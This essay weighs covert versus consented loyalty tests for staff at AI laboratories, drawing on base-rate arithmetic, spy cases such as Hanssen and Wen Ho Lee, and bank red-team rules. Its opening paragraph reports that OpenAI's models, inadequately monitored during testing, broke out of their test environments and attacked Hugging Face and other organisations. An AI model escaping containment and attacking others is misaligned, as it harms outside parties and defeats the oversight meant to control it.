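But the OpenAI case only partly fits the argument for trust, because staff did speak up. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries reporting by The New York Times, describes another warning, in which two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company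 Hugging Face and other organisations.

A supporter of covert tests could fairly reply that OpenAI's problem was inaction, which more trust would not have solved. Opponents can answer that staff whose warnings achieve nothing have less reason to give another, and that testing their loyalty afterwards would also insult them. Neither news report measures whether warnings became rarer, and both rely heavily on unnamed sources. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and takes protecting its technology seriously.

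### When an insider exploits trust

One objection to relying on staff trust for security is that a recruited insider depends on being trusted and can benefit from the halo effect. Moore and colleagues were surprised that insiders could stay on fairly good terms with their co-workers while betraying their employer and country. A friendly workplace therefore does not guarantee that anyone will notice a spy.

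Those who treat trust as a security measure answer that a laboratory can trust staff to report problems and still limit their access. It can divide its secrets into compartments, log downloads and require two people for the most sensitive operations. It can apply these controls openly to everyone, including the chief executive, so nobody has to take them as a personal accusation. The controls also work against an operative who joined under false pretences and whom kind treatment would not win over.

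The allegations against Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, suggest how such controls might help. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He also repeatedly searched for information about meeting rooms and calendars, according to the complaint as reported by ABC News. OpenAI could have set tighter limits on what the tool showed, or alerts for unusual searches, for every employee without deceiving anyone.

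A harder problem for positive deterrence is that better management may do little to stop someone who acts out of attachment to another country. The National Academies chapter cites a study of about 170 Americans who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007. Divided loyalties were the sole motive for fewer than 20% of the spies before 1990 but for 57% of those after 1990, although the later group was small. A staged bribe may do no better than good management, since money was the sole motive for only one person in the later group.

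Trust may help most when a recruiter is blackmailing an employee over a small breach. The threat of exposure is much weaker if the employee believes they can admit the mistake and get help. An employee who has seen a colleague punished for failing a covert test has less reason to believe that, and may keep giving the recruiter secrets.

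## The case for tests that staff agree to in advance

Under the middle view, a laboratory tells all staff that it stages approaches, explains the rules and asks for their agreement, but does not reveal when an approach will come or what form it will take. Employees still cannot tell a tester from a real stranger, so the test keeps some of the realism that supporters of covert tests want. The laboratory uses the results to improve its procedures and does not punish anyone for them.

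A test that staff agree to in advance can measure how well the laboratory's reporting process works. Suppose testers approach 40 researchers and 22 report the approach. The other 18 may have lost the reporting address, assumed that a chat about a conference talk did not count, or told a manager who did nothing. The laboratory can fix all of these problems without deciding who is loyal.

Medicine, airport security and European finance already use surprise tests that people know about in general terms, although individuals do not always have a choice about them.

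### Actors posing as patients

Unannounced standardised patients are actors who visit clinics with rehearsed symptoms so that researchers can see how clinicians treat ordinary patients. In a South African study, *Quality of care for tuberculosis and HIV in the private health sector*, general practitioners gave written consent to up to three such visits over six months, without knowing which symptoms the actors would describe. The researchers promised confidentiality and reported only combined results. Of the 385 eligible doctors they approached, 221 (57%) agreed, and actors completed 511 visits to 212 of them.

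Clinicians seldom recognise actors posing as patients. A 2009 review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, cites three studies that reported detection rates and puts those rates at 3%. In a Chinese study of online consultations, *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, researchers counted the rate as zero because no doctor voiced a suspicion, but a doctor may suspect an actor and say nothing. For *Community pharmacists' response to complaints of gastroesophageal reflux*, researchers in the United Arab Emirates instead asked pharmacists to phone them whenever they thought a visit had been a test.

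Low detection rates show that a trained actor can be convincing, but not that clinicians behave as usual after agreeing to a visit. A doctor can take more care with every patient for six months without ever identifying the actor. The doctors who agree may also differ from those who don't. Researchers in a Nigerian study, *Tuberculosis care quality in urban Nigeria*, obtained a full waiver of consent to keep their data valid.

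Consent does not rule out resentment either. *Simulation-based education*, an article on deception in medical training, warns that clinicians may feel betrayed when they learn that a patient was an actor, even if they consented months earlier, and could argue that they had not agreed to it at the time of the visit. The warning is based on reasoning rather than a count of clinicians who feel that way. The feeling could well be stronger in a research laboratory, because a staged recruiter would test something close to honesty on behalf of the employer, whereas the actors in these studies test medical skill, usually for outside researchers.

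### False weapons on the X-ray screen

Airport screeners rarely see a real weapon, and people get worse at spotting things that hardly ever appear. Threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that these false images make targets more frequent and give screeners regular feedback. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was false.

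According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The system is therefore closer to an announced condition of the job than to something each screener individually consents to. It has mainly been used for training and monitoring. Research linking feedback to motivation, and motivation to performance, suggests that it could also improve detection, but this argument is indirect.

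Real recruitment approaches are rare too, so researchers get little practice in reporting them. A laboratory could copy the immediate feedback by thanking anyone who reports a staged approach and telling them at once that it was a test. It could not easily test people as often. A false image costs almost nothing, but giving each of 1,000 employees as many tests as the South African doctors agreed to would take up to 3,000 staged approaches. Another difference is that nobody doubts a screener's loyalty for missing a false gun, which is a lapse of attention.

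### Simulated attacks on European banks

The Dutch central bank began the finance scheme, called TIBER (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in 2016. A red team is a group of testers who imitate real attackers. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019) recount in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* that participation was voluntary at first, partly to signal trust in the institutions. The central bank kept its supervisors out of the testing because institutions might otherwise avoid a demanding test for fear of penalties. It also put itself through a test in the pilot round.

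The European Central Bank (ECB) published a European version, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In the Dutch Association of Insurers' *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, a Dutch central bank official said that sixteen European central banks were working with the tests. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), EU law now requires financial firms identified by the authorities to undergo such testing at least every three years, although the TIBER-EU rules themselves are not legally binding.

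Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a bank consents to being tested without the consent of its individual employees. A small control team inside the bank manages the test, and the rest of the staff know nothing about it. Testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. They may deceive employees by email, by phone or in person, and may enter the bank under a false identity.

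Under the TIBER-EU framework, contracts with testers should rule out blackmail and "threatening or bribing employees". The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) also requires each test plan to set ethical limits on deceiving people and to describe how the testers will protect privacy. A staged bribe of the kind Roger Johnston recommends would break the TIBER-EU rules, while a friendly conversation under a false identity might not. The ban applies to cybersecurity exercises, so it does not settle whether loyalty tests should include bribes, but it does show that European authorities think a test can be demanding and realistic without them.

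Neither the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) nor its *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) contains a rule against disciplining an employee whom the testers fooled. The TIBER-EU framework says a test does not end in a "pass or fail", but this refers to the bank.

The *TIBER-NO Risk Management Guidance* (2026) from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, comes closer to the middle view. It suggests that banks obtain consent from everyone taking part, including employees, and tell union representatives that testing may happen. It also suggests that banks leave out people whom a test might harm and follow up quickly with anyone who falls for a deception. In April 2026 Norges Bank added to the guidance the risk that colleagues will suspect an employee taking part in a test is an insider threat.

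These are suggestions, and Norges Bank warns that many of them can make a test less informative. It also wants the staff who defend a bank's systems not to know about the test, which seems to conflict with asking everyone's consent. Asking staff for general agreement months ahead, without giving a date or details, could satisfy both aims. But the Norwegian and European documents are rulebooks rather than studies, so they cannot show how bank staff feel after a test has deceived them.

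### A programme for a research laboratory

A laboratory could combine features of these models. The design below is untried, and its deadlines and limits are only illustrations.

A board committee would authorise the programme each year by approving a written plan. A small control team of a senior executive, a lawyer and an elected staff representative would run it. Outside testers with no other business at the laboratory would approach staff, and any member of the control team could stop a test immediately. Senior executives and the security team would undergo testing first, as the Dutch central bank did.

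Every employee would receive a notice explaining what kinds of approach to expect, how to report one, what the testers record and how to withdraw. Nobody would face more than two approaches a year. Consent would be separate from the employment contract and would lapse after 12 months, which partly answers the complaint that an old agreement no longer counts. An outside administrator would keep the list of people who had consented, and would quietly leave out anyone who was ill or bereaved.

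Only the testers, the administrator and one adviser responsible for follow-up would see names. Executives and the security team would get totals for groups large enough that no one could work out who was in them. Managers would not learn which of their staff were tested, because in a loyalty test they would then know whom to watch. Norges Bank, by contrast, wants managers to know when testers target their staff with deceptive emails or calls.

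If someone did not report an approach, the adviser would speak to them privately within two working days, explain the test and ask what had made reporting difficult. teiss' *A human first guide to red teaming*, an article in the security trade press, recommends arranging counselling and support from human resources before a test begins, and focusing reports on lessons for the organisation rather than individual mistakes. The test result would stay out of the personnel file and not affect pay, promotion or access. After several missed reports, the adviser could offer extra training, much as airports do.

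An employee could contest a result within 30 days. They could see the testers' record, add an explanation (for example, that a message went to a spam folder), and ask a panel to correct or delete the entry. The panel would include an elected staff member and an outsider, but nobody from the control team.

Some disguises would be off limits:

- bribes, threats, blackmail and romance;
- stories about pay, bonuses, discipline or private life, which teiss also advises against;
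- pressure involving relatives abroad or immigration status;
- journalists, regulators, lawyers, union officials and safety campaigners, because an honest employee may need to approach a real one.

Testers could still pose as a conference contact, a supplier or a job recruiter who asks for too much detail, but they would request only harmless dummy files. RAND expects real intelligence recruiters to use several of the excluded disguises, so a good result would be weak evidence of how staff would respond to a capable intelligence service. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Leg-up Guidance* sets a similar limit for tests at banks, where testers may not set off a fire alarm to empty a building, even if a real intruder would.

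An employee might also report a fake foreign agent straight to the police. The ECB wants the control team to intervene in such cases and reveal as little as possible. Its *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows cover stories when staff notice something odd. A laboratory whose tests depend on staff consent would do better to tell the employee and the police the truth immediately.

The promise not to punish is the hardest part of the design. If an employee told the tester that they already sell documents to someone else, no laboratory could ignore it, so the laboratory would have to state in the advance notice that evidence of real theft goes to an ordinary investigation. An employee who only agreed to send the dummy file would keep their job and their access. Supporters of covert tests would object that this would leave a known weak point in place. The laboratory could tighten access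 for everyone in the same role, but if it acted against that one employee, staff would have little reason to believe the promise again.

### Consent under pressure and the effect of a warning

The South African researchers had no power over the doctors' careers, and 43% of those they approached did not take part. An AI developer controls its employees' pay, projects and sometimes their right to stay in the country. Many would sign the consent form because they feared the consequences of refusing.

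Refusing may also look suspicious. If 43% of a 1,000-person laboratory refused, 430 people would go untested. If only 20 refused, the programme would cover almost everyone, but those 20 would stand out, and a manager who learned their names might suspect they had something to hide. Keeping the list of refusals outside the company reduces this risk, though colleagues could still ask each other whether they took part.

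A laboratory could stop calling the arrangement consent and make testing an announced condition of the few posts with access to its most valuable secrets. Applicants could then turn such a post down, but people already in those posts would be much less free to refuse. Staff also have reason to be cautious because TIBER began as a voluntary scheme and became compulsory for some institutions in less than ten years.

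Another objection is that people change their behaviour only while they expect a test. Norges Bank makes a similar point that its defenders will probably go on alert if they learn of a test, which would distort the results. Staff might report every odd message in the month after the annual notice and then lose interest. The laboratory could check for this by spreading test approaches at random over the year and comparing reporting rates in the first and last months. A steep fall would mean that the programme mostly measured the effect of the notice, although the extra vigilance would still be useful while it lasted, since the aim is to get real approaches reported.

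Announcing the tests gives up some secrecy, which may matter for deterrence. Supporters of this compromise expect less resentment in return, but evidence from workplace monitoring is only an indirect test of that assumption.

Staff who know about the programme may mistake a real recruiter for a tester and play along out of curiosity. The notice would therefore have to tell them to report every approach, including any that looks staged. The control team could then check each report against the test schedule and send any that didn't match to the security team as a possible real approach.

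## Do covert tests catch or deter insiders?

A laboratory that stages approaches, whether secretly or by agreement, has to decide how much a failed test means. That depends on three numbers. The base rate, p, is the share of staff who really are recruited insiders. The share of those insiders who fail the test is s, and the share of honest staff who fail it is f. The chance that a person who fails is a recruited insider is then:

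sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The part before the slash counts the insiders who fail, and the part after it counts everyone who fails.

In a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 staff, two are recruited insiders, so p, the proportion of insiders, is 0.1%. If 20% of insiders and 1% of honest staff fail the test, a laboratory that tests everyone can expect 0.4 insiders and about 20 honest people to fail. Only about 2% of those who fail would therefore be insiders.

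The laboratory learns very little when an employee passes the test, because the chance that the employee is an insider falls only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,240.

### Why the base rate matters so much

US weapons laboratories have faced the same problem with polygraph screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses an example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The council's committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, which is better than it thought polygraphs could achieve in practice. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. A more lenient setting cuts that number to 39 but lets eight of the spies pass.

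The table compares these results with the invented laboratory and three variations on it.

| Case | Insiders who fail | Honest staff who fail | Chance that a failure points to an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented laboratory | 0.4 | 20 | 2% |
| Same, but every insider fails | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Same, but with 20 insiders | 4 | 20 | 17% |
| Same, but only 0.1% of honest staff fail | 0.4 | 2 | 17% |
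| Polygraph, strict setting | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, lenient setting | 2 | 39 | 5% |

Nobody knows what share of staff at a frontier AI developer are insider threats. The National Research Council thought that major security threats almost certainly made up far less than 1% of staff at US security agencies. The share could be higher at an AI developer, because several states have strong reasons to recruit from a small workforce. But even if 20 of 2,000 staff were threats, five out of six people who failed the hypothetical test would be honest.

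The same test is much more useful on people who are already suspects. In another of the Council's examples, a polygraph catches half of all liars. Someone who fails it has an 81% chance of being guilty if half the people tested are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance if 1 in 1,000 is. Similarly, if the laboratory gave the invented covert test only to people who already had an even chance of being insiders, about 95% of those who failed would be insiders.

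Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the laboratory tests everyone once a year for five years, and each result is independent. About 67% of insiders would fail at least once, but so would about 98 honest employees. If the laboratory instead acted only when someone failed twice in a row, 29% of the people it flagged would be insiders, but only 4% of insiders would fail both tests. Assuming independence probably also overstates how many insiders would fail at least once in five years, since an insider who knows how to pass one test can probably pass the next.

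Polygraphs are an imperfect comparison because ordinary anxiety can make an honest person fail one, whereas a covert test records what someone does. Few honest people would copy a secret file for cash, so a staged bribe might wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of them. But many would fail to report an odd message, so a laboratory that treats not reporting as failure could easily fail 45% of its honest staff.

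### Why a recruited insider may pass

An insider who already has a handler (the contact who gives instructions and collects the material) can safely report any other approach and will look loyal for doing so. A careful spy may therefore report approaches more reliably than loyal colleagues who are busy.

In that case a failed test can be evidence of innocence. Suppose that 45% of honest staff fail to report an approach, but only 20% of insiders do. In the invented laboratory, an employee who failed to report would have about a 0.04% chance of being an insider. That is less than half the chance for a colleague picked at random, so following up the failures would be a worse way to find insiders than choosing staff at random.

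Robert Hanssen, the FBI officer who spied for Moscow, once protected himself by reporting his own security breach. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) recounts that he broke into colleagues' computers and read highly sensitive files, then grew nervous and told managers what he had done, as if he had been exposing a security flaw. Nobody questioned him. An insider could use the same trick to pass a covert loyalty test, although Hanssen was not being tested.

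Hanssen also volunteered to spy. In 1979 he took a package to a Soviet military intelligence officer and offered his services. He volunteered again in 1985, to the KGB, and in 1999. An employee who plans to choose his own buyer can turn down every stranger, whether the offer is real or a test, and still sell secrets.

Covert tests are better suited to finding an employee who would betray the laboratory but has no buyer yet. That person has no handler to consult and may well take the offer. There may also be more such people than recruited insiders, which would make a given test more likely to find one. However, the laboratory would then be acting on a prediction, because someone who accepts a staged offer might never have received a real one.

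### Brian Kelley and the hunt for Hanssen

Before the FBI found Hanssen, it spent years pursuing Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley describes two of the traps it set. First, the FBI invented a case about a defector and told Kelley he had to take a polygraph to work on it. He passed. Later, a man came to his door in Virginia and said Kelley's "friends" were concerned, had a passport for him, and would get him out of the country. He told Kelley to go to a metro station the next evening.

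The next morning, Kelley reported the visit to a senior FBI official, not knowing that the official was leading the hunt for the spy. According to Kelley's lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators decided that only a brilliant spy could have beaten the polygraph and seen through the visit. David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the information available at the time had justified the focus on Kelley. But eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, and the Inspector General found that the squad had become so committed to its theory that it lost some of its objectivity.

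The investigators were wrong to treat Kelley's report as a sign of guilt, but their reasoning points to a limit of such tests. If a skilled spy would report a false approach, reporting one does little to clear a suspect. Suppose the investigators had thought there was an even chance that Kelley was the spy, and that the visit would have trapped 20% of spies and 1% of innocent people. His report should have lowered their estimate to about 45%, not raised it. The test was pointless if they were going to treat both a pass and a failure as signs of guilt.

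The Washington Times (2011) reported that FBI agents questioned Kelley for four hours on 18 August 1999, trying to make him confess. The CIA then suspended him on full pay, and he waited at home for about a year and a half. Meanwhile, the investigators spread word in Moscow that they would pay for information about the spy. They obtained a Russian intelligence file that included a tape recording, and someone from the FBI recognised the voice as Hanssen's. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001, and Kelley went back to work at the CIA.

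The hunt for the wrong man also helped bring Hanssen back to spying. He had broken off contact with the KGB in 1991. In spring 1999 he came across the investigation in the FBI's computer system and saw that it was aimed at a CIA officer. The Inspector General gives this discovery and Hanssen's debts as the two reasons he started again. Hanssen said he wanted to warn the Russians and so "save" the suspect, and he also craved the excitement.

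Simpler checks might have exposed Hanssen earlier. The FBI's computer system could record who searched for what, but nobody reviewed those records unless there was already an allegation. The Inspector General concluded that a review would have flagged Hanssen for investigation. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's home. The two men remember the conversation differently, but the Inspector General believed the supervisor heard enough to justify following up. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and the bureau had no procedure requiring him to pass it on.

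### The telephone calls to Wen Ho Lee

In August 1998 the FBI covertly tested Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory whom it suspected of helping China obtain warhead secrets. According to the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), an undercover agent telephoned Lee, claimed to represent the Chinese government and asked to meet him. Lee was wary and said laboratory rules required him to tell his superior about such a meeting. He agreed to come to a hotel, but called back about ten minutes later to say he had changed his mind.

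The agent then asked whether Lee had any material to send to China, and Lee said no. The next day he accepted a pager number in case he wanted to get in touch. He did not immediately report the calls, but he told his wife, who told a friend, who told the Energy Department's security staff. When counterintelligence officers asked him about the calls, he was vague and did not mention the hotel or the pager.

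Lee's test was inconclusive. He refused the meeting and offered nothing, but he kept a way to make contact and gave an incomplete account. A spy might behave this way, but so might a frightened man who thought he had already said too much. The Senate subcommittee, severely critical of both Lee and the FBI, believed that the calls strengthened the case for a surveillance warrant.

The FBI handled the result badly. The transcript took more than three months to reach FBI headquarters. Senators Thompson and Lieberman (1999) found in *Department of Energy, FBI, and Department of Justice Handling* that an agent told government lawyers in December only that the FBI's latest steps had produced no positive result, without mentioning that Lee had failed to disclose everything. The Energy Department's head of counterintelligence later called the operation unsuccessful and thought it might have alerted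 Lee to the investigation.

The calls also failed to uncover what Lee had been doing. Between 1993 and 1997 he had copied a large collection of nuclear weapons files to an unclassified network and then to portable tapes. An inspection of his computer could have revealed this, but the FBI believed it needed a warrant. Thompson and Lieberman discovered that Lee had signed a form in 1995 agreeing to monitoring of laboratory computers. The laboratory's counterintelligence officer did not learn of the form until 1999. It remains unclear whether the form would have allowed a full search.

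Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified data, but never with espionage. After 278 days in custody, he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information. The judge told him he had been "terribly wronged" by the conditions of his detention.

### Stings that produced clearer evidence

Two other FBI stings ended in convictions for more serious offences. Stewart Nozette, a scientist, had held high-level security clearances while working on US space and defence projects. He was already under investigation for defrauding the government when an undercover agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer approached him in 2009. Nozette supplied classified information for cash. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011 and received a 13-year sentence, which also covered fraud and tax offences.

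The physicist Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni had left Los Alamos in 1988 and had spent years promoting his own ideas about laser fusion when he came under suspicion. An FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official contacted him, and Mascheroni offered to help Venezuela develop nuclear weapons. He pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a five-year sentence.

The FBI stayed in contact with Nozette and Mascheroni long enough for both to hand over material, so neither case rested on one careless reply. But the two men no longer had jobs that gave them access to secrets, and prosecutors did not accuse Israel or Venezuela of seeking any. The stings caught people who were willing to betray secrets to a supposed foreign buyer, but they do not show that a staged offer would have caught a working spy with a real handler.

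The software company Rippling says it used a decoy to catch a spy planted on its staff by a competitor, Deel. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Corporate Espionage Is Breathtaking’*, Rippling claims that one employee searched its systems for "Deel" about 23 times a day over four months. To confirm its suspicions, Rippling set up a channel called "#d-defectors" on the messaging service Slack. Its general counsel then described the channel in a letter to Deel's chief financial officer, its head of US legal affairs and an outside lawyer. According to FindLaw, Rippling alleges that the employee began searching for the channel within hours.

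If this account is accurate, the decoy worked because hardly any honest employee could have failed the test. Someone who searched for that name so soon after the letter had very probably heard about it from one of the letter's recipients. In the formula, f is close to zero, so a failure is strong evidence even when insiders are rare. Rippling also did not have to befriend or bribe any of its staff. However, the method works only if a company can guess who is receiving its secrets. An AI developer that several foreign states and competitors might target would often not know where to send the letter.

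Deel denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether Rippling's account is true. A federal judge said in February 2026 that Rippling had alleged enough for its racketeering and trade-secret claims to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). Rippling's statement, *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice*, presents the ruling as a step towards trial. Daily Journal's *Deel seeks sanctions over Rippling's 'honeypot' spy trap* (2026) reported in September that Deel was accusing Rippling's general counsel of crossing an ethical line over the decoy.

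Kelley and Lee were suspects too, so earlier suspicion does not guarantee a useful result. It makes one more likely only if the suspicion is sound and the target's response is easy to interpret. No random test uncovered a spy in these five cases.

### Whether the chance of a test deters betrayal

A test that catches few insiders might still deter others. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some people because they believed it worked, whatever its accuracy. Even an agency that fails hardly anyone may deter spies, as long as staff are unsure how strict the test is. But the Council warned that too much faith in a test can lead managers to relax other precautions.

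Covert tests could deter in a similar way, by making every offer suspect. Suppose a bribe is worth $1 million to an employee and being caught would cost them the equivalent of $4 million. If the only risk is that the offer is a test, a purely calculating employee would refuse once the chance of a test rose above 20%. If staff received eight real offers a year, three tests would be enough, since 3 of the 11 offers (about 27%) would then be tests. Because real offers are rare, a laboratory might not need many tests to make accepting one look risky.

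The figures are invented, and the reasoning applies only to offers that resemble the tests. For example, if a laboratory never uses staged romances as tests, an employee has no reason to think that a new romantic partner works for the security team.

One episode in Hanssen's career suggests that fear of staged approaches can lead people to report real ones. In 1993 he walked up to a Russian military intelligence officer in a garage, said he was an FBI agent and tried to hand over a package of secrets. The officer refused it and told his superiors. According to the Inspector General, Russia then protested to the US government, apparently because it took the approach for an official provocation. The protest led the FBI to open an investigation, but the bureau failed to identify Hanssen, who followed the investigation's progress on its computers.

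Hanssen said that he would never have spied if he had thought detection very likely. He broke off contact in 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA were starting a new search for spies. He said that a requirement to disclose his finances would have deterred him more than any other security measure. A convicted spy may not be a reliable judge of his own motives. If Hanssen is right, the risk of detection can deter spying, but an open check on bank accounts could create that risk without deceiving anyone.

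FBI managers had proposed random polygraphs after the arrest of the CIA spy Aldrich Ames in 1994. The bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives, where the test marks honest people as disloyal. Hanssen began spying for the Russians again in 1999, and the bureau introduced random polygraphs after his arrest. The decision shows that avoiding false positives can also do harm, although nobody can say whether a polygraph would have stopped Hanssen.

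### Experiments on cheating and Moldova's tests of officials

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports a field experiment on deterrence in call centres. The employees asked people for donations and could earn more by claiming pledges that nobody had made. Their employer checked some claims by calling the supposed donors back. For the experiment, it secretly varied how often it appeared to catch false claims.

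When the employer seemed to catch less cheating, a significant fraction of employees cheated more, but many others did not. In its summary of the trial, Innovation Growth Lab notes that those who cheated more tended to see their employer as unfair or uncaring. It also reports a 78% difference in response between these employees and the rest, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

These results support the basic idea of deterrence, since some people respond to the risk of being caught. They also suggest that covert tests could backfire, because more people might need deterring if the tests led more staff to see their employer as unfair. But the researchers did not control how employees felt about the company, so resentment may not have caused the cheating. False pledges also bring much smaller gains and penalties than selling model weights, so a laboratory can infer little from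 the size of the effect.

Monitoring one behaviour may not deter other kinds of misconduct. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes an experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored some of the students for mistakes. Monitoring improved the work only when penalties were harsh, and it made the students less punctual. It had no effect on theft, and 10% of participants stole. By analogy, a programme of fake recruiters might teach staff to refuse strangers' offers without making them less likely to copy files and look for a buyer themselves.

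Moldova is a larger example. Its National Anticorruption Center has run covert tests of public officials since 2014, and officials know that the tests happen but not when. IPN's *Anticorruption agency starts testing public officials for integrity* reported at the launch that undercover investigators would choose whom to test according to the risk of corruption. A failure would lead within ten days to a report for disciplinary sanctions, which the official could challenge in court. The center notified about 1,000 public institutions so that their employees could sign to confirm that they knew about the programme. According to a Council of Europe review, presidential advisers also sign a statement acknowledging that they may be tested.

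At Moldova's food safety agency, only 23% of the employees tested received a "positive" rating, according to the newspaper Ziarul de Gardă, which covered corruption there between 2019 and September 2021. Covert tests can evidently find misconduct where it is common. Because the base rate is so high there, honest people probably make up a much smaller share of those who fail than they would in an AI laboratory.

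The result is less encouraging for deterrence, because at least five years after the programme began, most of the agency's tested employees still did not get a positive rating. The tests may still have deterred some corruption, since investigators pick their targets by risk and corruption might have been worse without the programme. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar agencies with and without tests, or the same agency before and after testing began. The result also may not carry over to AI labs, because food inspectors have regular chances to take small bribes, while most AI researchers may never meet a recruiter.

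### Why deterrence and detection conflict

Covert tests can deter staff only if staff know the programme exists, so a laboratory that keeps it secret deters nobody until word gets out. But a test can catch someone only if they don't recognise it. A laboratory that announces its programme but hides the timing of tests, as Moldova does, can hope for some deterrence and some detection. Each test also teaches staff what tests look like. If the testers always pose as conference contacts who want a file, employees will learn to report conference contacts, and a capable recruiter will pose as someone else.

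Catching insiders and deterring them also call for different definitions of success. A security team that wants to catch insiders needs some people to fail the tests. A programme that deters perfectly would produce no failures, but so would one whose tests every insider can recognise. A laboratory that sees only passes can't use the results alone to tell these situations apart.

### What a laboratory would need to measure

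Counting thefts would take too long to show whether a programme works. The simulation by Moore and colleagues, for example, produced about six insider incidents in 20 years at an organisation of 1,000 people. If a laboratory with that rate introduced covert tests that had no effect, it would still have about a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer incidents in the next 20 years.

Counting reports of real approaches would give quicker results. The laboratory could randomly choose which teams join the programme in the first year and which join in the second, then compare how many real approaches each group reports during the first year. If testing helps, the teams that joined first should report more. The laboratory would need to count suspicious contacts that staff noticed but did not report, perhaps through an anonymous survey run by outsiders. It would also have to keep the teams from telling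 each other about the tests, which would be difficult in one building.

To estimate f, the laboratory would have to define a failure in advance, follow up every one, and record how many people turned out to be honest and how many hours the inquiries took. The National Research Council recommended that agencies using polygraphs treat a failure only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. The same rule would make a laboratory's figures more reliable, because if it dismissed everyone who failed, it would have no way to learn who was innocent.

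The share of insiders who fail, s, is much harder to measure. A laboratory could ask volunteers to act as recruited insiders, give each a pretend handler and see how many the testers caught. But volunteers risk nothing, and the Council found the same weakness in polygraph studies that used mock crimes. Real insiders whom laboratories discovered by other means would be a better source. If several companies gave their test records to an independent body, it could count how many had passed. There would be few cases, but even three or four spies who had passed would be a serious warning that the tests miss insiders.

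The laboratory would also have to compare covert tests with other uses of the same money. For example, it could test one group of teams with staged approaches, review another group's file access more closely, and record how many confirmed security breaches each method found per hour of staff time. Lee's copying of files and Hanssen's searches for his own name both left traces in computer systems that an investigator could have found without deceiving anyone.

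## What happens to trust and conduct when staff feel suspected

Most of the people a covert test deceives are honest, and the harm it does depends largely on how they react. They may carry on as before, put less effort into their work or stop telling managers about problems. Researchers have studied such reactions for decades, but mostly to rules and monitoring that people knew about. People may react differently to being tricked.

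### An experiment on control and distrust

The best-known experiment is *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. Students in Zurich played a game for real money in anonymous pairs, with one player in the position of an employer and the other in that of a worker. The game has three steps:

1. The worker receives 120 points and the employer receives none.
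2. The employer either sets a minimum number of points that the worker must hand over or leaves the worker free to choose.
3. The worker decides how many points to hand over. Each one costs the worker a point and gives the employer two.

Before learning whether the employer had set a minimum, each worker stated how much they would give with one and without one, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare the same person's generosity in both situations. On average, workers gave more without a minimum. A purely selfish worker would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so an employer who expected selfishness would always set one.

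| Minimum the employer could set | Average contribution with the minimum | Average contribution without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 points | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 points | 25.4 | 26.7 |

The lowest minimum cut the average contribution by about half, while the highest made almost no difference, because a minimum affects selfish and generous workers differently. For example, three workers might freely give 0, 20 and 40 points, or 60 in all. A minimum of 10 forces the first to give 10. If the other two give as much as before, the total rises to 70, but if they take offence and give only the minimum, it falls to 30. A minimum of 20 gets more from selfish workers, which helps make up for what the others withhold.

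Most workers who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. In another version, the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10 themselves, and workers gave much more than when the employer had chosen the same minimum. The employer's decision to impose it therefore seems to have caused the offence. By analogy, researchers might resent a loyalty test less if a fixed rule clearly applied it to everyone than if they thought a manager had picked them out.

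Later experiments found a weaker effect. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants in total. Some workers again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to undermine the benefit of control significantly. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

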